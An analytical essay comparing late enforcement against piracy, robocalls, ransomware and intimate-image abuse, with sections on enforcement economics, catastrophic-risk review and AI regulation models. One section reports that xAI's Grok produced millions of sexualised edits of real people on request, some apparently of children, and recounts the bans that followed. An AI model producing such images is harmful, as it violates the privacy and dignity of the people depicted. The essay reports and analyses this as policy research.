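Free-speech groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported the act's aim but objected to the removal duty. A platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request, but the act protects it if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. If a platform thinks that a request has an even chance of being valid, and that the FTC would punish one ignored request in a thousand, keeping the picture has an expected cost of about $27. That is far more than a typical post earns, so removing the picture without looking closely makes financial sense. The act also lacks copyright law's formal procedure for contesting a removal. Critics fear that people will use the act against journalism, satire and lawful adult content. President Trump added to this fear when he told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to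 use the law for himself.

Supporters reply that the duty is narrow. It covers only intimate pictures, and Orrick notes that a request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture, contact details and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. Supporters also argue that wrongly removing a picture does less harm than wrongly leaving one up, because a platform can restore a picture but a victim cannot recall one that thousands of people have copied. The experiment on X partly supports them, since it suggests that platforms left to their own rules may do nothing. The critics are probably right that platforms have an incentive to remove too much. We don't know how much lawful material is lost this way, but platforms could help answer that by publishing the requests they receive and refuse.

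### Grok, and bans on the tools

In late December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users edit any picture on the site by asking Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users began asking it to undress people, and the results appeared in public replies. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) repeats an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced the estimate by classifying a sample and scaling it up. The group counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised and could not tell how many images lacked consent, so the number of unlawful images must be lower.

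Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the second week of January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12. The European Commission opened its own two weeks later. X first limited the feature to paying customers and then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. As with the New Hampshire robocall, regulators moved fast partly because they already had the powers. A 2025 British act had made it a crime to create such an image, but Britain did not bring that section into force until February 2026.

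The three jurisdictions now intervene at different points.

| | Sharing | Making | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Crime since May 2025 | No general offence for pictures of adults | No ban |
| England and Wales | Crime since 2015, with a broader offence since 2024 | Crime since February 2026 | Government announced a ban in December 2025 |
| European Union | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | The same duty covers makers only if they go on to share | Banned since December 2, 2026 |

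A ban on tools is an ex ante control, a rule that applies before any harm occurs. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's ban has two tests for companies that put an AI system on the market. The system is illegal if its purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It is also illegal if it can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. The second test matters more because it covers general-purpose products like Grok. A business that merely uses such a system breaks the rule only if it aims to make these images. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

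The way the ban became law suggests how much the Grok episode helped. The ban was part of a package the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's AI rules and delay some of them, which companies wanted. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that Parliament had fought for the ban. The package let lawmakers restrict one unpopular product while giving the wider industry more time.

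Minnesota passed the first American ban on nudification technology in May 2026, by 197 votes to one. It forbids companies to let users create realistic images of intimate body parts that the original photograph did not show. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on August 1. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Grok changed in Minnesota even before the judge ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The judge refused that request on September 4, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

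Some people who dislike both xAI and nudify tools think the company should win. Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, calls the law badly drafted and far too broad. Minnesota has a better argument than Congress had in 2002, because these images depict real people who can say how they were harmed. But the ban applies when a user creates an image, even if no one else sees it, and the courts have not yet decided whether a state may intervene that early.

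## The four cases compared

In three of the four cases, sustained enforcement came after the misuse was common. With piracy, enforcement started just as copying began to spread rapidly. The table lists the two forms of image abuse separately because their histories differ so much.

| | Piracy | Robocalls | Ransomware | Real intimate images | Synthetic intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First documented misuse | Late 1970s | Before December 1991 | December 1989 | 1980 | Late 2017 |
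| First law that plainly forbids it | 1976 | December 1991 | Before 1989 | 2004 (state), 2025 (federal) | 2019 (state), 2025 (federal) |
| First enforcement action | 1994 | By 2003 | 1990 | Early 1980s | By 2023 |
| Mass stage | 1999–2000 | By about 2012 | Between 2013 and 2020 | About 2010 | Between 2019 and 2023 |
| Sustained enforcement | December 1999 | 2021 at the earliest | 2021 | About 2014, unevenly | 2026 at the earliest |
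| First measured fall in misuse | 2024 | Complaints after 2017, calls in 2025 | 2022, then reversed | None known | None known |
| Law lag | None | Unknown | None | 24 years (state), 45 (federal) | Under 2 years (state), over 7 (federal) |
| Enforcement lag | About 20 years | At least 29 years | About 31 years | About 34 years | At least 8 years |
| From mass stage to sustained enforcement | None | At least 9 years | 1 to 8 years | About 4 years | At least 3 years |

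The enforcement lags are long partly because the count starts early. Counting piracy from Napster, rather than from when people traded files by modem, shortens its lag from twenty years to six months. The bottom row is a better measure of lateness but less certain, because nobody can date the mass stage precisely.

The date when sustained enforcement began is also debatable. The Justice Department traces its campaign against ransomware to 2014, when it took down GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that spread the CryptoLocker ransomware, according to its inspector general's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Strategy* (2024). But a single takedown isn't sustained enforcement, and the audit's examples of success date from 2021 or later.

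The lack of a law can explain much of the delay in only one of the four cases, intimate images. Piracy and ransomware were illegal from the start, and the robocall law was already about twenty years old when the calls became very cheap to make.

### Political economy

Piracy fits this explanation best. A few rich companies were losing money and sued within months. Image abuse fits too, because its victims were scattered and often afraid of publicity. Famous victims got help much faster than the rest.

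Robocalls fit this explanation less well. They annoyed nearly everyone, hardly anybody defended the scams, and the largest phone companies began tracing calls before Congress required it. A weaker version of the explanation still holds. Scattered victims may be able to get a popular law passed, since that takes little effort, but they are unlikely to follow the enforcer's budget for the next thirty years.

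The companies that the FCC regulates have more reason to follow it, because their fees pay for the agency. The Desk's *FCC to cut jobs at media, enforcement offices, requests smaller budget* (2026) suggested that broadcasters would watch whether planned staff cuts lowered those fees. The prospect of lower fees gives them a reason to want a smaller FCC, but it isn't evidence that anyone lobbied for one.

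Political economy explains the ransomware case worst, because many of the large companies hit preferred silence to a public investigation. Money and organisation seem to speed up enforcement only when the victims want it. Early lawsuits against piracy did not stop copying from becoming common, so political economy explains when enforcement starts better than whether it works.

### Salience

Fast action followed vivid events such as the fake Biden call, the hacking of actresses' photographs and the Grok pictures. But the record companies acted on a forecast rather than in response to such an event. WannaCry and the Taylor Swift fakes were also vivid, yet WannaCry led to no sustained campaign and the fakes led to no federal law that year.

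The ransomware case also suggests that a vivid event produces announcements more reliably than sustained work. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that the Justice Department had no higher priority than using every tool against such threats. The department's new task force, which Monaco credited with recovering the ransom, met only twice and kept no record of its decisions. The department's Office of the Inspector General considers it defunct. In 2022 the department set itself public targets for ransomware, but by May 2024 it had not published the required plan or any progress reports. Enforcement continued because the FBI and the department's computer crime section led it instead.

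Publicity may also change which cases investigators choose. The former prosecutor writing in Lawfare says that resources go to the most visible crimes, but are spent on finding whoever committed each attack. Longer investigations of the people who supply many attackers get less. Each U.S. attorney's office covers one district, so it has little reason to spend years on a Russian service with few victims in that district. The writer was arguing for more prosecutors, but this account of the incentives is plausible.

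### Staff, budgets and arrests

The FCC's Enforcement Bureau, which pursues robocallers, had 284 staff in 2010 (FCC, *Fiscal Year 2012 Budget Estimates Submitted to Congress*, 2011). By fiscal 2025, its staff had fallen by more than a third (FCC, 2026).

| Full-time staff | Earlier years | Fiscal 2025 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC Enforcement Bureau | 284 in 2010 | 175 | 161 |
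| FCC, whole agency | 2,015 in 2003 | 1,433 | 1,294 |
| FTC, whole agency | 1,746 in 1979; 894 in 1989; 1,051 in 2003 | 1,225 | 1,183 |

The FCC Enforcement Bureau's budget was $44.5 million in 2010 and $43.6 million in 2025, a large cut after inflation. The loss of robocall staff was probably smaller than these totals imply, because the bureau has other duties. Its field offices concentrate on radio interference, according to the FCC. Next TV's *FCC Considering Enforcement Bureau Field Office Cuts* describes a 2015 plan to reduce the number of field agents from 63 to 33.

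The FTC's staff hardly grew while its workload increased. The agency received about 1.2 million do-not-call complaints a year in the registry's first six years and about 5 million in fiscal 2021. By the FTC's own count, its staff was only 7 percent larger in 2021 than in 2003. Those employees also handle antitrust and other kinds of consumer fraud.

The FBI has far more people but has had trouble hiring computer scientists. For fiscal 2014 it budgeted $314 million and 1,333 positions, including 756 agents, for its main cyber programme, according to an earlier audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Yet it had not filled 52 of its 134 computer scientist posts, and five of its 56 field offices had no computer scientists on their cyber task forces (Infosecurity Magazine's *OIG*). The auditors blamed slow background checks and competition from private employers, among other things.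 The Justice Department's computer crime section had only about 45 lawyers in 2021, and they spent much of their time on training and advice, according to Lawfare.

The best-known estimate is that about 0.3 percent of reported cybercrimes lead to an arrest. It comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, published by the think tank Third Way. They counted 581 hacking arrests by state and local police in 2016 and 251 cybercrime arrests by the Secret Service. They had no FBI figure for that year, so they assumed it was similar to the 105 arrests in 2014 or the 49 in 2015. That gives a total of roughly 900 arrests, compared with 298,728 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre. If only one victim in six reports the crime, about 0.05 percent of all cybercrimes lead to an arrest.

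That ratio is very rough. The complaints include many frauds, while most of the arrests were for hacking. Counting only the 193,700 complaints that Eoyang and colleagues class as possible breaches or attempted breaches raises the ratio to about 0.5 percent. They contrast their estimate with the share of crimes that police cleared in 2016, 18 percent for property crime and 46 percent for violent crime. But a clearance rate counts solved cases rather than arrests, and one hacker may have thousands of victims. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

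Complaints have grown since then, passing 840,000 in 2021, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Keeping even the 0.3 percent ratio of arrests to complaints would have required about 2,600 arrests that year. The GAO's *Cybercrime* (2023) found that agencies record cybercrime in different ways, so it is hard to check whether that many arrests were made. Seven of the twelve agencies the GAO examined said that the lack of a shared definition made common measures harder to develop, Insurance Journal (2023) reports.

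More staff would not fix everything, because poor management kept the FBI from making full use of the people it had. The Justice Department wanted the FBI to act on 65 percent of reported ransomware incidents within 72 hours. The FBI managed 39 percent in fiscal 2022 and 47 percent in fiscal 2023, and "acting" usually meant contacting the victim or checking a database. Many field offices barely knew about the target until headquarters messaged them in October 2022, after which the response improved. The department's Office of the Inspector General also found that some prosecutors with overlapping cases did not share information. A separate centre that coordinated plans against two kinds of ransomware could not name any disruption that had started there.

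### Is capacity a cause or a political choice?

Much of the shortage was a choice. A 2021 Lawfare article estimated that $5 million a year would pay for a strike force of ten prosecutors and twenty agents working only on the suppliers behind cybercrime. That is about half a percent of the ransoms criminals collected worldwide that year. The article also notes that the Justice Department's organised crime section grew from a few lawyers to more than 60 in the 1960s, and that the department built a new national security division after the September 11 attacks. Governments can create capacity when they want to, though in the second example they did so after a disaster.

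Recent budgets also look like choices. The FCC's *2027 Budget Estimates to Congress* (2026) describes the agency as "well positioned" to do its job with fewer people. The FTC's chairman told Congress in 2025 that 1,100 staff would be enough, as Godoy reported for Reuters. But House Democrats warned that cuts at the FTC and the Justice Department could weaken action against scam calls (Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warn Robocall Scams Surging as Trump Cuts Enforcement* (2025)). Agency heads are likely to defend the budget of the president who chose them, so their assurances are weak evidence that they have enough staff.

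Plans for the FBI's budget have swung sharply. The administration's 2026 proposal would have cut $560 million and nearly 1,900 staff (Defense One, 2025). A year later, it requested about 18 percent more than Congress had provided for 2026 (FBI's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance*). The new request includes increases of $95.6 million for cyber operations and $311.7 million for fighting violent crime. Cyber was the bureau's third priority in the mid-2010s. The FBI (2026) now lists four priorities without naming cyber, though "Defend the Homeland" could include it.

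Limited capacity can still be a separate cause of delay, even when the shortage began as a political choice about something else. The FTC lost almost half its staff between 1979 and 1989, before Congress passed the robocall law, so nobody made those cuts to protect robocallers. But the agency was still smaller than it had been in 1979 when robocalls became cheap, and the shortage delayed enforcement against them.

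The TRACED Act gave the FCC new powers in 2019 but didn't lead to many more fines. The agency as a whole had 1,422 staff that year, its lowest number since at least 2000, so we can't tell from this result what the FCC would have done with both new powers and more people.

Some limits are harder to remove with money. The FBI had funding for computer scientists but couldn't hire them, and the United States can't make Russia extradite a suspect by spending more. Governments can sometimes work around a weak enforcer by giving the job to another body. Sivan-Sevilla points out in The Regulatory Review that the European Union gave the European Commission power to enforce its newer laws on digital platforms because national privacy regulators had proved weak. Staffing is therefore mostly a political choice, while skills and jurisdiction depend less on political choices.

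### Legal limits and uncertainty about the harm

Another possible explanation is that the law prevented earlier action. Jurisdiction is already part of the capacity explanation, which leaves free speech and the immunity of internet companies. Both mattered a great deal for intimate images, because the Supreme Court struck down an early ban on synthetic images and Section 230 protected websites that hosted real ones. But most states could probably have acted against the sharing of real images years earlier than they did, since New Jersey had a law against it in 2004 and two state supreme courts later upheld similar laws.

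Legal limits explain less of the delay in the other cases. The *Cox* decision protected internet providers only after two decades of lawsuits over piracy. Courts have blocked some rules on lawful telemarketing, but the Constitution does not protect car-warranty scams. In these cases the law affected whom enforcers could pursue more than when they started.

Officials might also have waited because they didn't know whether the harm was serious. Piracy is strong evidence against this as a general explanation, because enforcement came faster there than in any other case, even though economists were still arguing about the damage years after the record companies sued. Congress had also recorded the scale of automated calling in the 1991 act.

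Uncertainty is a better explanation for the late enforcement against ransomware. The FBI's internet crime centre received 2,673 ransomware complaints in 2016 and about 2,825 in 2023, so an official relying on complaints would have seen almost no growth. Victims reported losses of $59.6 million to the centre in 2023, while financial firms reported about $1.1 billion in ransom payments to FinCEN, roughly eighteen times as much. The two figures measure different things, and the FBI's leaves out lost business and repair costs, but the government's most obvious source of information still made the problem look far smaller than it was. Weak enforcement contributed to this uncertainty, because victims have little reason to report a crime if they expect nothing to happen.

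### Chokepoints and individual offenders

Enforcers in all four cases tried punishing individuals and also pressured companies or services that many offenders depended on. The second approach usually looks more successful.

| Case | Action against individuals | Action against chokepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Lawsuits, settlements or threats against at least 30,000 Americans, with no clear fall in copying | Megaupload shutdown, after which film studios' digital revenue rose by an estimated 6.5 to 8.5 percent |
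| Robocalls | FCC fines of about $662 million from 2021 to 2024, almost all unpaid | About 1,400 phone companies disconnected since January 2025, though calls were already falling |
| Ransomware | Occasional arrests, often when suspects travelled | BlackCat and LockBit takedowns, with reported U.S. payments down by a third in 2024 |
| Intimate images | A small number of convictions, with no measured fall | X removed all 25 test images reported under copyright law and none of the 25 reported under its own rule |

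Of the chokepoint results, only the Megaupload estimate compares countries, and the experiment on X measured whether pictures were removed, not how much abuse occurred. The evidence that chokepoints solved the problem is therefore weaker than the evidence that punishing individuals achieved little. The French law against file sharers is a partial exception to the latter because it apparently raised music sales, although it relied on internet providers to deliver the threat.

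Chokepoints should work better because offenders often share a few suppliers. Lawfare reports that in 2020, 199 cryptocurrency deposit addresses received 80 percent of the money sent from ransomware addresses, and 25 received 46 percent. Disabling one of those addresses could affect many criminals at once. The advantage shrinks if suppliers are easy to replace, as small phone companies are, or if a new design does without them, as file-sharing networks did after Napster.

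An individual can also be a chokepoint. The Lawfare article's author helped to prosecute the developer of a program for secretly controlling other people's computers, which customers had used in more than 100,000 actual or attempted intrusions. Arresting the developer punished an individual but also removed a supplier. The number of offences that depend on a target probably matters more than whether the target is a person or a company.

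Agencies have been moving in this direction. The Justice Department has shifted from arrests towards disrupting ransomware groups, partly because most offenders are out of reach. The FBI estimates that its unlocking tool for BlackCat's victims spared them about $99 million in ransom demands. That probably overstates the savings, since some victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower ransom. To curb robocalls, the FCC proposed in March 2026 to require more disclosure from every company that obtains phone numbers, including those that get them from a reseller (Reed (2026), in *FCC Intensifies Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls with New Numbering Policies*).

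### The selection problem

The four misuses are well known because they spread. If enforcers or companies stop a misuse early, it leaves few victims, complaints or court cases, and people may never think to cite it as an example. A list of well-known misuses will therefore contain mostly those that were not stopped early.

We can't tell from these four cases whether late enforcement is normal or rare, because in all four the misuse became common before governments stopped it. Suppose people could misuse 100 technologies, and governments stop 90 of the misuses before they become common. Anyone who studies the other ten will find late enforcement almost every time, and they would find the same if governments had stopped none of the 100.

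The same problem affects the search for causes, so the comparison needs to include cases of early control, such as the 1970s restrictions on gene splicing.

The four cases are also not fully independent. They are mostly American cases from the same few decades, and they share agencies, courts and the internet. A single cause, such as American lawmakers' reluctance to burden internet companies in the 1990s, could have delayed enforcement in several of them.

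The selection problem does not weaken the counterexamples, though. WannaCry was a vivid disaster that started no campaign, and that is true however many early successes the list leaves out.

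## Models of when it pays to enforce

An honest agency with a limited budget might sometimes be right to wait, even though late enforcement looks like a failure. To study when waiting makes sense, economists use models that weigh the cost of enforcement against the harm it prevents. If a sensible agency would have acted earlier, the delay needs some other explanation.

### Becker's condition

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article first published in 1968, treats crime as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. In the simplest version, the law deters an offence when

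*probability of punishment × penalty > gain from the offence*

A 5 percent chance of a $2,000 fine, for example, deters an offence worth less than $100 to the offender. A government can raise the expected penalty by catching more offenders or by increasing the fine, and increasing the fine is usually cheaper. The model therefore seems to favour rare but severe punishment.

A severe penalty has little effect if nobody can collect it, as with most of the FCC's robocall fines. Becker also mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects offending more than the size of the punishment does. Kleiman (2005) explains in *When Brute Force Fails* that this is because many offenders are impulsive, short-sighted and badly informed, so a small chance of a long sentence years later does little to deter them.

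In Becker's model, catching offenders costs money, and at some point preventing one more offence costs more than the harm that offence would cause. Good enforcement can therefore leave some misuse unpunished. But maintaining a given chance of conviction costs more as the number of offences rises, which creates a problem when a misuse spreads quickly.

### Enforcement swamping

Mark Kleiman, a scholar of drug policy and crime control, described that problem in a 1993 paper on enforcement swamping. Suppose an offence brings a gain of 1 and a penalty of 10, an agency can punish up to 100 offences a year, and every offender is equally likely to be punished.

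| Offences a year | Risk of punishment | Expected penalty | Does offending pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10 | No |
| 500 | 20% | 2 | No |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 | Break-even |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.5 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | Yes |

The agency can punish 100 offences a year. If there are fewer than 1,000 offences, the risk of punishment exceeds 10 percent, which is enough to deter offenders. At 10,000 offences, restoring a 10 percent risk would take 1,000 punishments a year, ten times the agency's capacity, even though the law and the penalty have not changed.

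This system has two stable states. Suppose 10,000 people could each commit the offence once a year. If 900 of them do, the expected penalty is about 1.1, which is more than the gain, so some stop. The risk to the rest then rises and more of them stop, until hardly anyone offends. If 1,100 people offend, the expected penalty is about 0.9, which is less than the gain, so others join in and the risk keeps falling until all 10,000 offend. The tipping point, in number of offenders, is the agency's capacity times the penalty, divided by the gain.

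A new technology can push a misuse past the tipping point by letting more people commit the offence. It can also lower the tipping point by making each offence easier to commit, which raises the net gain. If the gain doubles to 2, the tipping point falls from 1,000 offences to 500.

Early enforcement takes fewer resources because the agency needs only enough capacity to make its threat believable and rarely has to carry it out. Late enforcement requires a surge in capacity, though the surge can be temporary. In Kleiman's example, 1,000 commuters can either pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 fine, and one attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the expected fine is $3. Four attendants would raise it to $12, so some commuters would start parking legally. The rest would then face a higher risk of a ticket, and eventually one attendant would be enough. Kleiman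 suggests that ten attendants might end illegal parking in a week, because drivers would quickly notice that they got a ticket every time.

Even so, an agency may be unable to pay for a surge, because it can't borrow against the savings that would follow. A crackdown also increases punishment at first, so officials may abandon it before it works. Both obstacles could delay enforcement even if everyone involved is honest. An agency that ranks problems by the harm they do this year will put a rare misuse near the bottom. By the time the misuse reaches the top, the agency may no longer be able to afford the surge.

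In "The Dynamics of Deterrence" (2009), Kleiman and Beau Kilmer looked for a way to deter rule-breaking with fewer resources. Kleiman's essay *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* illustrates the idea with two people, Al and Bob, who can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The enforcer can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each faces an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. But if the enforcer announces that Al will be punished first, Al faces a certain $15 penalty for breaking the rule, so he obeys. Bob is then the only possible target, so he obeys too. The enforcer gets full compliance without punishing anyone, and in theory the same method works with any number of people.

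*Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016) acknowledges that the trick works best if the enforcer can easily detect violations and knows who the potential offenders are. Robocallers change their names and ransomware gangs hide abroad, so a priority list of offenders would have many gaps. But the FCC does have a list of phone companies, and it could announce that it will first disconnect the one that appears in the most tracebacks. This is another reason to expect enforcement to work better against chokepoints such as phone companies.

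In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) model an enforcer that cannot hire staff at short notice. They also find two stable states, and show that extra resources can sometimes make crime worse. Maximum penalties for moderate offences can backfire during a crime wave, because an offender who faces the same punishment for a more serious crime may as well commit that one instead.

### Evidence from drugs and tobacco

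Illegal drugs are the best-studied test of swamping. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) think that many drug markets can be stable at either low or high use. When few people use a drug, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, and even modest policing puts each at high risk. If the market then grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, each seller's risk falls by half.

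They give several further reasons to expect early enforcement to work better:

- New high-level dealers usually learn the business from existing ones, so arresting a few dealers early can hold back supply.
- Preventing one person from starting may also prevent the friends whom that person would have introduced to the drug.
- In an old market, dealers leaving prison have few other jobs open to them and can replace the newly arrested.

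But Caulkins and Reuter concede that there is "next to no direct empirical evidence of quality" on whether enforcement holds back new markets. Their examples are only suggestive. Methamphetamine was already popular on the West Coast in 1995 but became widely used in Missouri only later, and enforcement may have delayed its spread. The supply of LSD dried up around 2001, according to one account because a few key producers had been imprisoned. The selection problem that affects the four misuses of technology also makes successes hard to recognise.

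The history of cocaine doesn't fit the theory well. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price had fallen to a quarter of its 1985 level. If the risk to each seller controlled the market, cocaine should have become more expensive. A defender of the theory could reply that the increase in risk was too small to reach the tipping point, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Caulkins and Reuter know of no democratic government that has returned an established mass drug market to a low level. Local police have had more success in driving open street dealing out of sight, although this doesn't necessarily reduce drug use.

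Early enforcement is also cheap only if somebody notices the problem in time. In almost all the drug models, the tipping point is close to the low-use state, perhaps at a tenth or a fifth of the eventual level of use, so a market may pass it before officials recognise a problem. *Modeling the response of illicit drug markets to local enforcement* (1993), which analyses one of Caulkins's models, finds that gains from a crackdown can disappear quickly if police let the market return.

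Tobacco research adds an argument for early enforcement but little direct evidence. Prieger and colleagues, whose work was funded under a contract with the tobacco company Altria, argue that governments should step up enforcement before a new restriction, such as a ban on menthol cigarettes, creates a large illegal market. They also warn that if smokers keep buying when enforcement pushes up the price, illegal sellers earn more in total, and the extra money may attract violence.

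The evidence for concentrating enforcement is better. Prieger and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of programmes that warned particular gangs or offenders that violence would bring swift punishment, and usually offered them help as well. Ten of the studies found a statistically significant fall in crime. The police could identify these offenders and often meet them in person, so the results may not carry over to anonymous misuse.

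In models of swamping, offenders respond to the risk of punishment by stopping. The models leave out that people may redesign the technology instead, as programmers did with file-sharing software after the music industry sued Napster. Where people can do this, starting enforcement early may gain only a little time.

### The case for waiting

Even if early enforcement is much cheaper, a government may have good reason to wait, and the best one is that it doesn't know which technologies will turn out to be harmful. Controlling all of them means paying for many unnecessary controls, while waiting would let it learn from experience which harms are real.

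Suppose early control of a technology costs 50, including the benefits people lose. The technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and control would prevent all of the harm.

| Loss from waiting if the technology is harmful | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of early control | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 50 | Wait |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | Break-even |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | Control |

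Waiting is better if the first misuse costs less than 500, because the government can learn whether the technology is harmful at a small loss and then act. If the first misuse costs 10,000, the government learns the same thing but loses far more than control would have cost. The chance of harm is the same in every row, so being unsure whether a danger is real is a good reason to wait only when the first harm is small enough.

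The example leaves out the cost of late control, which the government still has to pay if the technology proves harmful. If late control also costs 50, the expected cost of waiting rises by 5 and the break-even loss falls from 500 to 450. If swamping has made late control ten times as expensive, the 10 percent chance of having to pay 500 adds 50 to the expected cost of waiting. Waiting then costs as much as early control even if the first misuse does no damage. So a government that ignores swamping will overestimate the value of waiting.

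The model also leaves out some reasons to wait. Early control may not work, and if it prevents only half the harm, the break-even loss doubles to 1,000. Later control may also be better designed, since the government will know more by then about how people misuse the technology.

The 10 percent chance of harm is a further weakness, because people who disagree about a new technology usually disagree about this number. But the government may not need to know it precisely. If the possible loss is 10,000 and control costs 50, control is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 0.5 percent. Someone who says 2 percent and someone who says 20 percent should therefore both favor control. If the loss were 1,000, the threshold would be 5 percent and they would reach different decisions.

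Waiting to enforce also has little value if it doesn't produce information. Many companies hit by ransomware did not report the attacks, and waiting longer would not have made them do so.

### Control before harm or liability after it

A government that decides to act early can impose controls before harm occurs, such as a licence or a safety rule, or rely on the threat of lawsuits afterwards. In a 1984 article, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety", the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between the two.

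| Consideration | Favours ex ante control when | Favours liability when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The regulator understands the risk better | The party creating the risk understands it better |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed that party's assets | The party could pay for all of it |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims may never sue | Victims will probably sue |
| Administrative cost | Checking compliance is cheap | Harm is rare, so few cases reach court |

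A company's ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company could spend 5 on a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a harm of 10,000. The expected harm is 100, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But if the company owns only 100, it can't lose more than that in court. Its expected liability is 1, so it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Larger awards would make no difference.

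The same limit applies to criminal fines. Prieger and colleagues explain that the ideal fine in Becker's framework is the harm divided by the chance of punishment, as long as the offender can pay it. If the harm is 10,000 and the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the fine would be 100,000. Prison can add to the penalty for an offender without money, but only if the police can arrest them and they care about avoiding prison. Someone who expects to die in an attack, or who lives in a country that won't extradite, has little reason to fear either penalty.

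Two of Shavell's considerations therefore support ex ante control of many kinds of misuse, because offenders often can't pay for the harm and victims often can't find them. The fact that companies usually understand their products better than regulators do may favour liability instead. Administrative cost also counts against ex ante control, because a licence burdens every user, most of whom would never misuse the technology. Making AI developers liable for misuse, as some have proposed, would bring in richer defendants, but even a very large company could not pay for a big enough catastrophe.

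### How official cost-benefit review treats catastrophes

American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them. In principle, this review should favour control when the possible loss is large enough, as in the waiting example. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that in practice the government often ignores such risks. At the time, no public assessment of a regulation had tried to value reducing the risk of pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI.

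One reason is that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 is an expected loss of 100, enough to justify a control that costs 50. If the agency treats the 1 percent as zero, the control has no measured benefit, however large the possible loss. Circular A-4, the main White House guidance, also applied only to formal rulemaking, so an agency that never proposed a rule did not have to analyse the cost of doing nothing.

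Averages based on experience can also mislead, because some harms have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme cases are rare but large enough to dominate the total. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 incidents each cause 1 unit of harm and the other causes 10,000. The average is about 11. An agency that has seen a random half of the incidents has a 50% chance of having missed the largest one, in which case it would estimate the average at 1.

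Some critics think cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for catastrophes. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that putting a probability on a catastrophic pandemic or a nuclear war is misleading, because nobody has a sound basis for the number. People who share this view often prefer the precautionary principle, which in most versions recommends strong action against an extreme threat even when its probability is unknown.

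Phillips-Robins defends cost-benefit analysis with an argument from Milton Friedman. People who refuse to state a probability still have to act, and their actions imply one. For example, someone who takes the New York subway must think an attack that day is very unlikely. The argument shows that officials can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't show that the implied probability is any good. Officials also can't use that probability to make the decision, because it can only be worked out after they have decided.

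The precautionary principle has a problem too, because delay can be dangerous. A ban on research with dangerous viruses might prevent a laboratory leak but also prevent a vaccine. Phillips-Robins recommends keeping the numbers but requiring agencies to explain their reasoning in words, especially when a decision depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. This seems sensible. Agencies could also state the probability at which their decision would change, since it is easier to judge whether a risk is above or below, say, 0.5 percent than to defend a single estimate.

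### Models of regulating AI

In recent models, a government can adjust how quickly people adopt a technology, rather than only choose between waiting and control. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology, such as generative AI, that raises productivity in many industries but might be open to misuse. In the model, society learns about the risk over time, and the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up.

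The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), also reports that faster technical progress calls for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. This makes sense if rapid progress increases the possible damage before anyone has learned how likely misuse is. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage. One rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the tentative recommendation drawn from the model as a tax on machine learning combined with limits in particular industries.

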